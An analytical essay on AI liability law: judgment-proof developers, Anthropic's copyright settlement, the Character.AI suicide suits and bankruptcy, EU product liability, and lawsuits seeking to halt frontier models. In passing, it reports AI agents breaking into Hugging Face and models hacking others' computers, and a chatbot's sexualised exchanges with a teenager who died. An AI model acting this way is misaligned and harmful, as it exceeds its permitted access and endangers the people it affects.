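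Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay "judgment proof", and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such defendants have too little incentive to take precautions. Suppose a developer with assets of $10 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of causing $1 trillion in harm (invented figures). The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so society would gain from a safeguard that removed the risk for $100 million a year. But the developer can't lose more than its $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year, and a company that cared only about money would not buy the safeguard. Shavell (2005) adds that such a company will also take part in dangerous activities too often.

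In private lawsuits, the wealth of the leading developers is an advantage to the plaintiff. An agency may struggle against Alphabet's lawyers, but a person with a good claim would much rather sue Alphabet than a start-up, because Alphabet can pay the damages. This advantage is lost only when the harm is too large for even Alphabet to pay for.

One possible remedy is to make companies hold minimum assets or buy liability insurance. American nuclear operators must insure each reactor and contribute to a shared fund, and the insurance and fund together cover about $16 billion of claims. Insurance can also improve safety if insurers can check what companies do and charge careless ones more. But insurers may not want to sell this coverage. Irreplaceable Education Fund cites Anthropic's November 2026 warning to prospective shareholders that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover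 a catastrophic AI incident.

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) finds that using both regulation and liability generally works better than using either alone. In the model, regulation alone fails to reduce risk appropriately because the regulator lacks knowledge, and liability alone fails because some companies escape suit or can't pay. When the two are combined, regulators can set a basic standard that every company must meet, and the threat of lawsuits gives companies that know more about their own risks a reason to exceed it.

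### Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement

Private plaintiffs have won far more from an AI developer than any authority with an open case has. In August 2024, authors sued Anthropic over the books it used to train its Claude models. The judge ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully bought books was legal, but that downloading millions of pirated copies to keep in a library was not.

American copyright law sets statutory damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, depending on how serious the infringement was. For the roughly 480,000 works in the Anthropic settlement, the total could have been anywhere from $360 million to $72 billion. That gave Anthropic a strong reason to avoid a jury trial, and it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per work, only a year after the authors sued. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that a judge has since given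 the deal final approval and set aside about $101.5 million for the lawyers. Their share is just under 7%, so the complaint that class-action lawyers take too much has little force here.

Copyright owners who sued outside the class action have found it harder. Anthropic argues that authors who left the settlement to sue on their own have run out of time (Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*). Another group of writers wanted to sue Anthropic, Google, xAI and three other companies together, but a judge made them bring separate cases, so they have to pay for the same work several times (Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*).

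The settlement is weak evidence of whether private lawsuits can enforce AI safety rules. Copyright law gave the authors a right to sue, damages set by statute for each work and a list of owners, while SB 53 gives the public none of these.

### The chatbot deaths

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to chatbots modelled on fictional characters and celebrities. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after a long, sexualised relationship with one of the bots. She also sued Google, because Character.AI's founders had worked on the underlying technology there. Google rehired them in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal.

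In May 2025, the judge allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product for some of the claims and declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026, both companies agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability or details of the terms in the filings.

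Families' lawsuits against Character.AI seem to have changed its product before the cases ended. In October 2025, the company announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its bots. The FTC was already investigating chatbots' effects on children, so the change can't be credited to the lawsuits alone, but no authority had ordered the company to make it.

Secrecy limits what anyone else can learn from such a settlement. The next family doesn't know what a claim is worth, regulators don't see the evidence, and no higher court decides whether a chatbot is a product. Class-action settlements are less secret because a judge has to approve them in public.

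OpenAI faces similar claims over ChatGPT. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) counted more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT was responsible for the death of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose case also appears in Florida's lawsuit. Causation is hard to prove in any suicide because several things may have contributed, but these families at least have transcripts of what the chatbot wrote.

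Many technology companies try to keep such disputes out of court. Their terms of service require users to go to arbitration, a private process with no jury, and to give up the right to join a class action. The US Supreme Court upheld this kind of clause in 2011. Lawyers have partly countered these clauses by filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once. In 2020 a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with about 5,000 couriers, at a cost of roughly $9.5 million in fees before anyone had considered a claim. Arbitration clauses also don't bind people who never accepted the terms, such as the victims of a cyberattack by somebody else's AI agent.

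### What Character.AI's bankruptcy means for claimants

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It blamed high costs along with "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The costs were probably the larger problem, since the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month by August and its computing bill had long been higher than its revenue.

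CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) puts the company's assets at between $50 million and $100 million, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, but claimants can collect only from what it has now.

An American bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against a company. People who say the company harmed them have to file claims in the bankruptcy, where they normally rank behind lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy. If $30 million were left for ordinary creditors owed $150 million (invented figures), a family with a $5 million claim would receive $1 million. Outsiders can't tell whether the five families who settled in January already have their money, because the terms are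 secret.

The buyer is unlikely to pay the rest. Character.AI is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), so people with old claims would generally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company newly created by an investment firm, won the app with a bid of more than $32 million. Only $24.7 million of that is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney would pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology.

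The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that attorneys general from 42 states, who say 2.1 million of the accounts belong to minors, have tried to block the sale of users' data. Character.AI says the buyer won't get under-18s' accounts. The states' objection concerns privacy, so it may protect the children's chats without getting their families any more money.

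Claimants may recover more from other defendants. Google isn't bankrupt, so a family that can show Google shares responsibility could still collect from it. Insurance may also cover some claims. But a person harmed by a small AI company with no rich partner could win in court and still receive very little.

### Europe's new liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for harm caused by defective products, and claimants don't have to prove carelessness. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. A company can't use its terms of service to exclude this liability.

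Claimants still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but the directive helps them with both. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult. If a product breaks a compulsory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court must presume a defect unless the company proves otherwise. A breach of the AI Act could therefore help an injured person win, at least where the duty breached counts as a product safety requirement.

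The directive leaves some large gaps. Only individuals can claim, so it would not have helped Hugging Face after OpenAI's agents broke in. Companies can usually defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and AI developers will try this defence. The directive also doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make some of those other claims easier for people who had to prove that a company was at fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. Claims outside the Product Liability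 Directive now depend mostly on each country's own law.

Europe has something close to a private right of action for groups. Approved consumer organisations can enforce the AI Act through collective lawsuits, and they can ask a national court to stop a breach that may harm consumers, even if it hasn't yet. But these organisations are often short of money, and European lawyers have less to gain from funding a case than American lawyers do.

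### Suing before anyone is hurt

A skipped safety test may harm nobody for years, or ever. Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*, point out that private plaintiffs need a concrete injury to have standing, the right to bring a case, while an agency can act on a risk alone. American federal courts apply this requirement strictly. In 2021 the Supreme Court considered a class of 8,185 people whom a credit bureau had wrongly flagged as possible terrorists or criminals. It allowed damages only for the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses, because the others had faced only a risk of harm.

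After a catastrophe, many people would have standing to sue, but they would have trouble proving causation. Victims of a biological attack would have to show that the attackers used a particular model, that the attackers couldn't have got the same help elsewhere, and that the skipped test would have led the developer to block that help. The developer would also argue that the attackers, not the company, caused the deaths. Even a successful lawsuit could only compensate the survivors, because the attack would already have happened.

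Four nonprofits are trying to act earlier. On 12 November 2026, they asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). By the following day, no judge had ruled and no defendant had filed a response (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

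The nonprofits chose a state court and the Unfair Competition Law, which avoids the federal test for who can sue but sets its own. Until 2004 anyone could sue under this law on the public's behalf, and some lawyers used it to extract settlements from small businesses such as car repair shops. Voters then limited it to people who have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court ruled that an organisation can qualify if it had to divert staff time or other resources to respond to the practice it is challenging, so the nonprofits could plausibly qualify.

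Winning will be much harder. The complaint calls five practices unlawful, including the development of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental tasks. No statute forbids developing it, so the nonprofits have to rely on broader arguments such as public nuisance. Their claim about models that hack other people's computers looks stronger, because hacking is already illegal and the incidents have happened. A judge who agreed could order better containment during testing, which is far more likely than a halt to the whole industry. Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under this law, so they may get nothing without an injunction.

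A request for a court order can have an effect before a judge rules. In September, Florida's attorney general asked for a ban on new OpenAI models without outside oversight. OpenAI said it paused training its most capable models after that filing and would not resume until it had added safeguards. But another lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A developer could therefore face some private plaintiffs who want it to stop and others who want damages because it slowed down.

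Legislators could avoid the standing problem by letting private parties sue for the state's penalty instead of their own losses. California already does this in employment law, where workers can sue for penalties on the state's behalf and keep 35% for themselves and their colleagues. Under the federal False Claims Act, whistleblowers who report fraud against the government can sue in its name and receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Their cases brought in more than $2.4 billion in fiscal 2024.

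Letting people sue on the state's behalf for a share of the penalty would suit AI developers' duties quite well, because it would give employees who know about a skipped test a reason to come forward. But the reward has to justify the risk to their careers. A 30% share of one SB 53 penalty would be at most $300,000, which is not much for an engineer who earns seven figures and may never work at a leading developer again. The same share of New York's $3 million maximum for repeat violations would be up to $900,000. The state would also need a way to stop lawyers from filing hundreds of suits over late paperwork. The False Claims Act lets the government take over a case or ask a judge to dismiss it. With similar powers, an attorney general could block trivial suits and let serious ones proceed at private expense.
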